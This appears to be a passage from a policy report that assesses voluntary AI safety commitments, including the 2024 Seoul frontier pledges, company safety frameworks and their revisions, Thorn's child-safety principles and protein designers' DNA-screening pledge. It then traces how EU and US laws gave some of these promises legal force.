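Several people told Transformer that the commitments were a good first step because companies could adopt them faster than legislators could pass a law, and policymakers could see how particular measures worked. That is an advantage in a fast-moving field, but checking whether companies kept the commitments was slow. The first comprehensive assessment appeared in August 2025, more than two years after the first companies signed and too late for any open-weight models released in the meantime.

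## The Seoul commitments of 2024 and the companies' safety frameworks

The companies that signed the White House commitments promised to test their models, but they did not say what results would stop a release. Sixteen companies went further in May 2024, when they agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced at an international AI summit in Seoul. Each company agreed to decide in advance the most risk it would accept, and to publish a safety framework explaining how it would stay within that limit. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

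The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later. Unlike the White House list, this one included developers from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Several of these developers publish the weights of their main models, so the Seoul commitments had a better chance of influencing open releases.

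### What the companies promised

The companies agreed to assess the risks of each frontier model before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. They also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they chose them, and plan what to do if a model crossed one. They committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could bring the risk back below the threshold.

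This promise was stronger than any the White House had obtained. But each company sets its own risk thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", so a company that tolerates a lot of risk can easily keep its promise.

The Seoul text does not distinguish between publishing weights and offering a closed service, and a promise not to "deploy" a model presumably covers both. But the text applies only to frontier models, which it defines as those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. A company whose open-weight model trails the best closed one by a few months could argue that the promise does not apply. The White House text of July 2023 had much the same gap.

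The commitments also allow the companies' approaches to "evolve in the future", provided that the companies publish the changes and their reasons. This clause covers all eight paragraphs, including the promise not to deploy. Read literally, it lets a company drop even that promise if it explains why.

The commitments named no inspector and set no penalty. The British government already had some reason to want both, because four leading developers had agreed at its 2023 summit to open their systems for testing before release, and by late April 2024 three of them had reportedly not given the government's testers that access. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible department whether voluntary promises were enough, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

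### How a framework works: Meta's example

Under most frameworks, if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must add certain safeguards or stop. To apply this rule, the company describes a threat, tests the model for the abilities the threat requires, compares the results with a threshold, adds safeguards and decides what to do with it.

Meta (2025) published its Frontier AI Framework a week before the Paris summit. The framework is a particularly useful example because Meta said in it that the company intended to keep releasing models openly.

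Meta began with catastrophic outcomes in two areas, cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. An outcome counted only if it was plausible, catastrophic, impossible with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. One example was the spread of known biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill. For each outcome, Meta described threat scenarios, such as a small group learning to carry out complex laboratory procedures.

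It then listed the abilities a model would need to help. For the laboratory scenario, these included reproducing complete protocols for complex biological experiments and interpreting scientific data. Meta would first test whether a model had such abilities. If it did, testers would look at the whole scenario, perhaps with an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help while a control group uses only existing resources such as textbooks and the internet. Meta would typically repeat its tests as training neared completion.

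The results would place the model at one of three levels.

| Level | What the model does | What Meta said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Gives no significant help with a threat scenario | Release it |
| High | Gives significant help, but not enough to carry out a scenario | Not release it, and add safeguards to bring the risk down to moderate |
| Critical | Makes a scenario possible that would not otherwise occur, with no adequate safeguard | Stop development and restrict access to a small number of experts |

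Meta therefore had to assess the risks of an open release, run the relevant tests and reduce the model's risk to the moderate level before publishing weights. A leadership team would then approve the release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. Meta would involve external experts "where appropriate", but it did not have to publish the results first or give an outside assessor a say in the decision.

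The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* welcomed Meta's admission that some models might be too dangerous to release, but criticised the company for considering only misuse by people, not the risks of AI agents acting on their own.

Meta's thresholds are hard for outsiders to apply. Meta set no numerical cutoff for "significant" help because it thought the science of testing was too immature to provide one. Senior staff make the final judgement. This is reasonable given the state of the science, but it means two honest teams could test the same model and reach different decisions.

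The critical level also depends on what other companies have released, so the problem of the rising baseline applies here too. A model reaches this level only if the scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If another developer has already published a model that makes the scenario possible, Meta's model would not reach the critical level, even if it's just as dangerous.

Meta could also move a model down from the critical level by changing the framework. If a model made a threat scenario possible, Meta would pause development and investigate whether other obstacles to the catastrophe remained. If so, Meta would add them to the framework as new scenarios and reassess the model. This makes some sense, since someone who can design a weapon may still be unable to build it. But it also lets Meta redefine its limit after a model has reached it.

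The safeguards are the weakest part of Meta's framework when it is applied to open weights. Meta gave four examples: fine-tuning, filtering for misuse, blocking users by location or sanctions status, and staged release. People who download a model can get around the first three. Staged release can give defenders time to prepare, but it does not change the final weights. If Meta applied its rule strictly, it could hardly ever publish the weights of a model that had tested as high risk. Meta promised to consider how attackers might enhance a model with other tools, but the framework did not require testers to remove the model's safeguards before testing it.

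### Who published a framework

By September 2024 only four companies had published a framework, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Several others published theirs shortly before the Paris summit. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, eventually listed twelve, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. At the deadline, xAI had produced only a draft.

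IBM and Samsung partly met the commitment to publish a safety framework. IBM summarised its existing practices but did not publish a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published one for AI that runs on its devices.

The other six signatories (01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) had published no safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the companies' documents and still included none from these six. In 2026, well after the deadline, staff of Zhipu, by then called Z.AI, helped to write a risk framework for open-weight models.

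Twelve out of twenty is a respectable result for a voluntary scheme with no penalties. But five of the six companies that published nothing are open-weight developers, so the scheme worked worst among the companies whose releases nobody can undo. These five may have thought their models too weak to count as frontier models, which would be a fair reason not to test for every danger. But they should still have published a short document giving that reason and explaining what would change their minds.

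### How good the frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Each framework received between 0% and 100% on each criterion, with firm promises scoring higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores.

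| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
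| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

These scores are very low partly because the researchers deliberately chose demanding criteria from industries with decades of practice. A more useful comparison is with what the companies have shown to be possible. A company that copied the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%.

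The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did, so a careful company with a vague document can score worse than a careless one with a detailed document. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The rankings also depend on the method. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind here because it described its threat scenarios more explicitly, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers companies' research and model documentation, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

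Ten of the twelve companies had a fairly clear procedure for deciding whether to develop or deploy a model, which was probably the main thing the Seoul commitments asked for. But all twelve scored below 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk they would tolerate. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and seven said nothing about internal audits.

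Seven companies also said little or nothing about how fine-tuning and other additions after training could make a model more capable. This is a serious omission for open weights, since anyone can make such additions after a release. Microsoft did better, promising to retest its models at least every six months to account for fine-tuning and new tools. But if a retest of an open model gave a worrying result, the company could do little more than warn people.

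The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause, had experts grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The 37 indicators cover six areas, including current harms and information sharing as well as safety frameworks. In July 2026, the framework grades ranged from B− to F. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic came first overall with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, while DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed.

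DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI received the same overall grade, although DeepSeek had never signed the Seoul commitments, Mistral had signed them, and xAI had signed them and published a framework. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI and its grades involve a good deal of judgement, but its ranking and that of Stelling and colleagues both put Anthropic first, slightly ahead of OpenAI.

### Late reports from Google and xAI

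Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a short model card for it about three weeks later. The company had called the release experimental and said documentation would follow when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British legislators signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of violating its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring those commitments and that the model had gone through safety checks, including some by outside testers.

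Google has a point about the wording, since the Seoul signatories agreed to report publicly on their models' abilities and limits but set no deadline for reporting on a particular model. The legislators have the better argument about the purpose of the promise, because the public was already using the model, whatever Google called the release. The delay probably did little harm because Gemini 2.5 Pro was a closed model. If Google had published the weights, a report three weeks later would have come too late to prevent harm.

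The case against xAI is stronger. In its draft framework of February 2025, the company promised a final version within three months, but took about six. In July, before the final version appeared, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing test results.

xAI's final framework was also weaker than the draft. Stelling and colleagues report that the draft contained specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks, and that xAI removed the thresholds in August. xAI had also promised to have outsiders test its safeguards, but the final version said only that it "may" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted copies of its publications. The draft committed xAI to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency, while the final version left this to the company's discretion.

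xAI may have removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, or it may have decided that they were badly designed. The order of events does not show which, and xAI published no explanation, although the Seoul text required companies to give their reasons for changes of this kind.

### Looser wording at Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind also loosened its framework while Stelling and colleagues were studying it. One version set a threshold for models that speed up AI research and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. In the next version, the threshold was progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function", and allowed itself to justify deploying a model on the grounds that the deployment added little to the risk from competitors' models. Stelling and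 colleagues found no clear justification for these changes.

Meta's revision is harder to judge. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the successor to its 2025 document, changed the instruction for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and for critical-risk models from "Stop development" to "Develop with mitigations". The change for high-risk models is smaller than the new wording suggests, because the 2025 framework already allowed Meta to release such a model once safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. The new framework keeps that condition and requires Meta to validate the safeguards. The change is more important at the critical level, where Meta can now keep developing a model if it considers catastrophic risks "within acceptable levels".

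Other parts of the new framework are stricter. Meta added loss of control over AI systems to the risks it covers, and it now usually tests a version of the model without safeguards, which is the right approach for weights that other people can modify. A model can now reach the high level by contributing "substantially" to a threat scenario. Meta also promised to publish a report on each new frontier model and to update it if a closed model becomes an open one. The reports are due only "in a timely manner", so Meta could publish one after releasing the weights without breaking its promise.

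Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or eliminated earlier promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Meta nevertheless rose from sixth place to fourth in the same edition of the institute's index. Because the overall grade also reflects transparency, a company can improve its grade by disclosing more even while giving itself more freedom.

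### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. The company promised stricter safeguards as its models reached higher levels of ability. If it could not provide them in time, it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The promise to pause applied regardless of what other companies did, until Anthropic withdrew it on 24 February 2026.

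The company now distinguishes between safeguards it plans to adopt by itself and those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. It does not commit to adopting the industry-wide safeguards by itself. It also publishes safety goals for itself, which it says are not "hard commitments", and releases a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it had found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Second, governments had acted slowly, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.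 Third, some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

These reasons rested on an argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company admitted that this had not yet happened. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that the company also told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

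Anthropic still promises to delay what it calls "highly capable" models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk, it will wait until it can match their safeguards. It may pause in other cases but does not commit to doing so.

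These conditions are sensible in principle, and conditional promises can support cooperation when companies can see what their rivals are doing. But AI companies keep much of their work secret, as OpenAI found when it tried to learn who was copying GPT-2. The second condition also fails if a single competitor has poor safeguards, so one developer that published the weights of a highly capable model without containing the risk would release Anthropic from that duty.

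Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the most significant revision yet of Anthropic's policy. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that AI companies' safety commitments were worthless, since others had little reason to make such a promise if the company best known for one could not keep it.

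In Anthropic's defence, it explained the change at length, as the Seoul text requires. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. The revision was also less sudden than it looked, because the version in force since 2025 already let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, on the grounds that its models would then add little risk. The new policy is stronger in one respect than anything Stelling and colleagues found in 2025, because when it calls for an external review, the reviewers can publish criticism of the company as long as they protect confidential information.

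The argument about competition is serious, but Anthropic could have foreseen it in 2023. It already had competitors then, and an unconditional promise was valuable mainly because it would hold even if they did not follow. The difficulty of interpreting tests is a better reason to revise the policy, because the company learned something new. But that difficulty supports widening safety margins as much as it supports dropping the promise to pause.

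### Whether a company can bind itself

A company that can rewrite its promise is still under some constraint, because it has to get the change through its own procedures, explain it to staff and put up with criticism. It will usually keep the promise until keeping it becomes harder than changing it.

Anthropic's record fits this description well. In May 2025 it activated stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, including filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic says that its policy led it to develop these safeguards and that the cost was reasonable. Some other companies have introduced similar filters. The requirements for more capable models looked much harder to meet, and Anthropic rewrote the policy before those requirements applied.

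Anthropic had already made smaller revisions. In October 2024 it extended the time allowed between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing left its teams too little time to improve their methods. On 14 May 2025, in the same month that it activated the stricter safeguards, it decided that its security standard for those models need not protect against sophisticated insiders, reasoning that attackers were more likely to get around the safeguards than to steal the weights. Both explanations are plausible, but a company can't expect outsiders to rely on its future requirements if it relaxes a current one just as it takes effect, even for a good reason.

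By July 2026 Anthropic's policy had gone through nine versions in less than three years. The company's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, but does not need its agreement. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company has followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. The auditors of Responsible Care had a similarly narrow job, and researchers found no clear effect on emissions or accidents.

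Laws can penalize companies for breaking their own safety frameworks, and California now allows fines for this. A company can avoid such a fine by changing its framework first, unless the law also limits what the company can change.

Under Anthropic's rules, the company must publish a new version of its safety framework on or before the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. An open-weight developer with the same rule could relax a threshold and publish a model's weights on the same day, and restoring the threshold later would not bring the weights back. A developer could make its framework much more credible by promising that looser terms will take effect only after several months' notice, which would give outsiders a chance to object before the weights were released.

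## Pledges on abuse imagery and biological design, 2024 to 2026

Safety frameworks cover several kinds of catastrophe and let each company decide how much risk to accept. In spring 2024, two groups made narrower promises. AI companies agreed to principles against child sexual abuse material, and biologists who design proteins with AI promised, among other things, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. Both groups included developers who publish model weights, and the group that signed the child safety principles also included a website that hosts other people's models.

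### Abuse images in the training data

The developers of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator released in 2022, trained it on parts of LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion links to captioned images on the web. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding links to child sexual abuse material in the index, including more than 1,000 confirmed images. LAION, the German non-profit that compiled the index, took it offline and published a cleaned version in August 2024.

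Cleaning the training data helps only future models, and even for those it is not enough by itself. A model trained on both adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children may be able to combine the two and produce abuse imagery without having seen any.

Runway, which had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed the model from Hugging Face, its main host, in August 2024 without publicly explaining why. Other people's copies stayed online. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) cites a November 2024 analysis which found that version 1.5 was the most popular base model among offenders on dark-web forums for child sexual abuse. Some of that evidence may predate the removal, but in 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, was still hosting version 1.5 and models derived from it.

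### What the companies promised

Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, wrote the principles with All Tech Is Human, an organisation that promotes responsible technology. Thorn (2024) named nine signatories in the announcement on 23 April 2024: Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Amazon and Invoke, which makes image-generation software, brought the total to eleven. Neither Runway, which released Stable Diffusion 1.5, nor Hugging Face, the model's main host, is among the signatories.

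The duties follow a model through three stages:

1. In training, companies promised to avoid data with a known risk of containing abuse material, to remove and report any they found, and to address the danger of mixing depictions of children with adult sexual content. They also promised to test whether their models could produce abuse imagery, and to develop ways of identifying AI-generated images.
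2. At release, they promised to assess their own models before hosting them and to keep abusive content off their services. Those that host other people's models promised to minimise the hosting of models that generate abuse imagery. Developers would also "endeavor" to describe their child safety measures in each model's documentation.
3. After release, they promised to remove two things from their platforms and search results: models built to make abuse imagery, and "nudify" services, which create fake nude pictures of real people.

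These duties are much more specific than a promise to release models responsibly, although Meta (2024) said that it would apply them "as appropriate". The promise to test is hard to carry out because, as Meta told Thorn, American law forbids creating child sexual abuse material even to test a safety system. A developer therefore has to look for indirect signs that its model could produce such material. Outside researchers checking the developer's results face the same restriction.

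The companies also agreed to publish regular progress reports. Thorn (2025) hoped these would inform the public and create pressure where necessary. Meanwhile, standards bodies turned the principles into something auditors could use.

### A year of progress reports

Civitai and Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, began reporting in July 2024, and Invoke followed in October. The larger companies' first reports appeared in October 2025, in Portnoff and Simpson's account of the year to April 2025. Each company could answer a survey, link to its own report, or do both. Stability AI, the signatory most closely associated with open image models, only linked to its own report. Thorn did not verify what any company told it.

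Companies could also let Thorn compare their answers with their promises and list what was missing. Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral agreed.

| Company | What it reported | What Thorn found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai | It had removed 258 models built to make abuse imagery and blocked 380 attempts to upload such models | Tests of models before hosting them, fixes for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its derivatives, and child safety details for each model |
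| Invoke | It blocked models on Thorn's list of known abusive ones, in both its online service and its downloadable software | Checks on images in the online service, and a way for users of the downloadable software to report models |
| Metaphysic | Staff reviewed all training data, and only employees could use its models | Regular testing for abusive abilities |
| Mistral | It removed all nudity from image training data and assessed all newly hosted models | Deterrence built into its open models, tests of older models, and child safety details in its documentation |

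Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered the survey, and their entries on training and release list no gaps, though they may still have had some. Anthropic, for example, said a year after signing that it was still setting up a system to compare its training data with known abuse images. Ranking the companies by the number of listed gaps would therefore penalise the four other companies that had agreed to let Thorn look for gaps.

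The reports do contain evidence of useful work. Google said that in 2025 it found abuse material in several training datasets before training any models on them, and reported the material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. If a company plans to publish a model's weights, the best time to find such material is before training.

Civitai's record is more mixed. It had removed 183 abusive models by January 2025 and 258 by the time of the annual report, and it checked daily for further copies. But it still did not test models before hosting them, a gap Thorn had listed in July 2024 and in every report since. In October 2024 Civitai reported no new progress and cited other priorities. It later said it lacked the hardware and automated tools to test uploads on this scale. That is a real difficulty, but without these tests the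 site relied heavily on users to report abusive models, which other people could already have downloaded by then.

The figures are unaudited and call for some caution. In October 2024 Civitai said it had blocked over 400 attempts to upload abusive models, but a year later it reported a total of 380 since joining. The company may have changed how it counted.

The contrast between hosted and downloaded models is clearer. Civitai runs some image models on its own servers, where it detected 338,292 prompts that broke its rules on child exploitation. Invoke detected 3,302 on its online service and reported them all. It had no figures for its downloadable software and acknowledged that people use that software in ways it "cannot fully control".

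In its summary of the year, Thorn (2025) called model hosts and search engines "untapped chokepoints". It also found that developers had given openly released models almost no tools for tracing AI-generated images. It advised companies to give open-weight models the same safeguards as closed ones, including cleaned data and documented tests, and to invest in protections that survive tampering.

### Payment firms and the law

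When Civitai removes an abusive model, it records the file's digital fingerprint and blocks further uploads of the same file. A modified file would normally have a different fingerprint, so this check would normally miss it, and the uploader can also go to another site.

Payment firms had more influence over Civitai than Thorn's reports did. The site tightened its rules on sexual content in spring 2025 under pressure from these firms. Its card processor dropped it in May anyway because it still allowed explicit AI-generated images. Within days, Civitai banned all models and images depicting real people, partly to satisfy potential replacement processors. People had used many of the banned models to make sexual images of women without the women's consent.

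Payment firms could act this quickly because Civitai needed their services to sell credits. But they applied their own commercial rules, which also restricted lawful adult content, and they could not put similar pressure on people who share models for free. That July, 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

Criminal law backed the principles from the beginning, since child sexual abuse material was already illegal and American companies had to report any they found. Newer laws cover more of the tools and services involved. The US Take It Down Act, adopted in May 2025, requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours after the person shown reports that they did not consent. In the European Union, a ban on AI nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission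 announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

These laws apply to companies that never signed the principles, and they may also lead some signatories to do more. Mistral told Thorn that it was waiting for the final details of the EU's AI Act before it added child safety information to its documentation or chose how to label AI-generated images. Mistral had promised to do this work without waiting for a law, though it is understandable that a company would not want to do it twice.

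### Protein designers and their DNA suppliers

Protein-design software helps scientists create proteins that do not exist in nature, for use in vaccines and medicines and as industrial enzymes. It could also help somebody design harmful ones. In October 2023 the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a meeting on this danger, which led to *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI*, dated 8 March 2024.

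More than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries soon signed the commitments, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. They included the institute's director David Baker, the Nobel laureate Frances Arnold and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. GeekWire noted that researchers at Google DeepMind, which developed the protein-structure program AlphaFold, were not among the early signatories. By April 2025, 186 people had signed, including two from Google DeepMind. The scientists signed as individuals and did not commit their universities or companies.

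Most of the ten commitments are broad. Signatories promise to do research that benefits society, report worrying conduct and keep evaluating their software for "meaningful" risks. Suggested measures include testing software before release and limiting access if they cannot resolve a serious risk. But the text also sets a presumption of openness and lets each signatory carry out the commitments in ways "appropriate for them".

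In the third commitment, which is far more concrete, signatories agree to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that can show they follow the industry's standard screening practices. Screening means comparing each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. The reasoning is that a protein designed on a computer can do no harm until somebody makes it, and making it normally requires DNA.

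This kind of checkpoint is especially attractive for open-weight models because it works the same way whether the customer used a closed model or a downloaded one. Eminent protein designers are not the customers screening is meant to stop, so their promise helps mainly by sending business to suppliers that screen, which gives other suppliers a reason to start.

The commitments do not appoint anyone to check compliance or set a penalty for breaking them. Signatories promised to review risks at regular meetings. A January 2025 workshop built on the commitments with a list of actions for scientists, policymakers and funders, published as *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*. Checking the DNA promise would be fairly easy, since a laboratory's purchase records show which suppliers it used, but public evidence that anyone has done so is hard to find.

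### From voluntary screening to a condition of funding

DNA suppliers had been screening orders voluntarily for years. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to concern over the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002. In 2009 several suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to develop common safeguards. Many of the largest suppliers now screen orders.

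In June 2026 the heads of several of these suppliers signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. Baker, Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, also signed. The Foundation for American Innovation, a policy group that helped organise the letter, published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories argued that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept people from obtaining biological weapons, but they admitted that the evidence about present threats was "genuinely mixed".

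The suppliers also had a commercial reason to want a law, because screening costs money and a supplier that skips it can undercut one that screens. The White House acknowledged this problem in a policy it issued on 5 November 2026, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers.

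Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. A federal standards agency will verify the screening systems and test whether they work. Researchers who break the rule can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, and a violation can count against their whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

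This is close to the protein designers' third commitment, but it adds an inspector and a penalty. The National Institutes of Health did something similar in 1976, when it turned the recombinant DNA scientists' recommendations into conditions for grants. The protein designers probably deserve only a little credit, because officials and suppliers had been working on screening long before 2024.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a later administration could revise it. Bills in both houses of Congress would go further. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that suppliers elsewhere may adopt American rules to sell to American customers.

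In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) warn that advances in biotechnology and AI have already made some current screening methods inadequate, and that screening could turn out less robust than they had hoped. They write for Sentinel Bio, a funder that wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They are optimistic about the improvements under way, but screening that needs constant updating is a weak reason to stop worrying about what developers release.

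### What Evo 2's developers left out

In 2025, the Arc Institute in California released Evo 2, an open-weight model that predicts and generates DNA sequences. Two of its lead scientists, Brian Hie and Patrick Hsu, had signed the protein design commitments. For safety, the developers excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms. They kept the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria, so *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025) overstates the exclusion when it describes the data as free of viral genomes.

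This was a sensible way to carry out the commitment to reduce risks before release. The developers also published the training data, so outsiders could confirm that the genomes were missing.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that further training could efficiently restore abilities the exclusion was meant to prevent, and concluded that data filtering was not resistant to tampering in this setting. The tests measured how well the model predicted genetic sequences, which is far from showing that anyone could use it to make a dangerous virus. The exclusion also still limits how much the published model helps people who cannot retrain it.

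The result qualifies the more encouraging evidence about filtering in language models. Leaving data out of training cannot do much to stop someone who has that data and knows how to use it. This is also true of image models, which offenders have fine-tuned on abuse images that no responsible developer would have included.

### Are narrow promises easier to keep?

A narrow subject seems to make companies more willing to take part. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but published no safety framework. It did answer Thorn's survey and let Thorn list its shortcomings. It is much easier for a company to describe how it filters out nudity than to announce what would stop it from releasing its next model.

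Specific duties also make failures easier to identify. Thorn could name the exact test that Civitai was not running, while critics of the Seoul signatories often had to argue about what a promise meant. But Civitai's failure persisted through four reports, so identifying it was not enough to get it fixed.

Shared revulsion helps for a similar reason. No respectable company wants customers who are looking for child abuse imagery, so none loses much business by turning them away, and any that don't risk disgrace. It is costlier to restrict lawful adult content, which brings in users, and to supply the computing power needed to test thousands of uploads. Civitai made less progress on these costlier measures until payment firms threatened its income. Criminal law also covers child abuse imagery, so it is impossible to tell from Thorn's reports how much of the companies' good conduct came from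 revulsion and how much from fear of prosecution.

One advantage of a supply-chain checkpoint is that fewer people have to cooperate. DNA suppliers can stop a dangerous order even if every developer of biological models has published its weights. But a determined buyer may need only one careless supplier, and the suppliers' own request for a law suggests that they did not expect voluntary screening to solve this problem. Abuse imagery has no equivalent checkpoint, because the image itself is the harmful product and anyone with a downloaded model can make one at home.

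## Laws that made some promises enforceable, 2025 and 2026

The American policy on DNA orders gave a voluntary practice legal force by making it a condition of funding. Promises about AI models have gained legal force in three other ways. The European Union endorsed a voluntary code as a way to meet compulsory duties. California and New York require large developers to write their own safety rules and can fine them for breaking those rules. Under much older laws against deception, a company can be liable for a false statement about safety, whether or not the law required the statement.

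### The European code

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Act describes these duties broadly, and in July 2025 the European Commission published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help companies meet them. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is mainly for developers of the most advanced models.

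Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties apply whether or not a company signs. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign must "demonstrate compliance through other means".

About 26 companies signed at the start, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (Kroet, 2025). The European Commission also lists Anthropic, Cohere and Black Forest Labs. Several of these companies publish the weights of at least some of their models.

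Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that it created "legal uncertainties" and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews (2025). xAI signed only the safety chapter, saying that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek did not sign either, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. Some of the most important open-weight developers therefore did not sign.

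Meta seems to have faced few consequences so far for refusing to sign the Code. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. But the Commission has not announced any fines yet, so signatories have not benefited from smaller ones.

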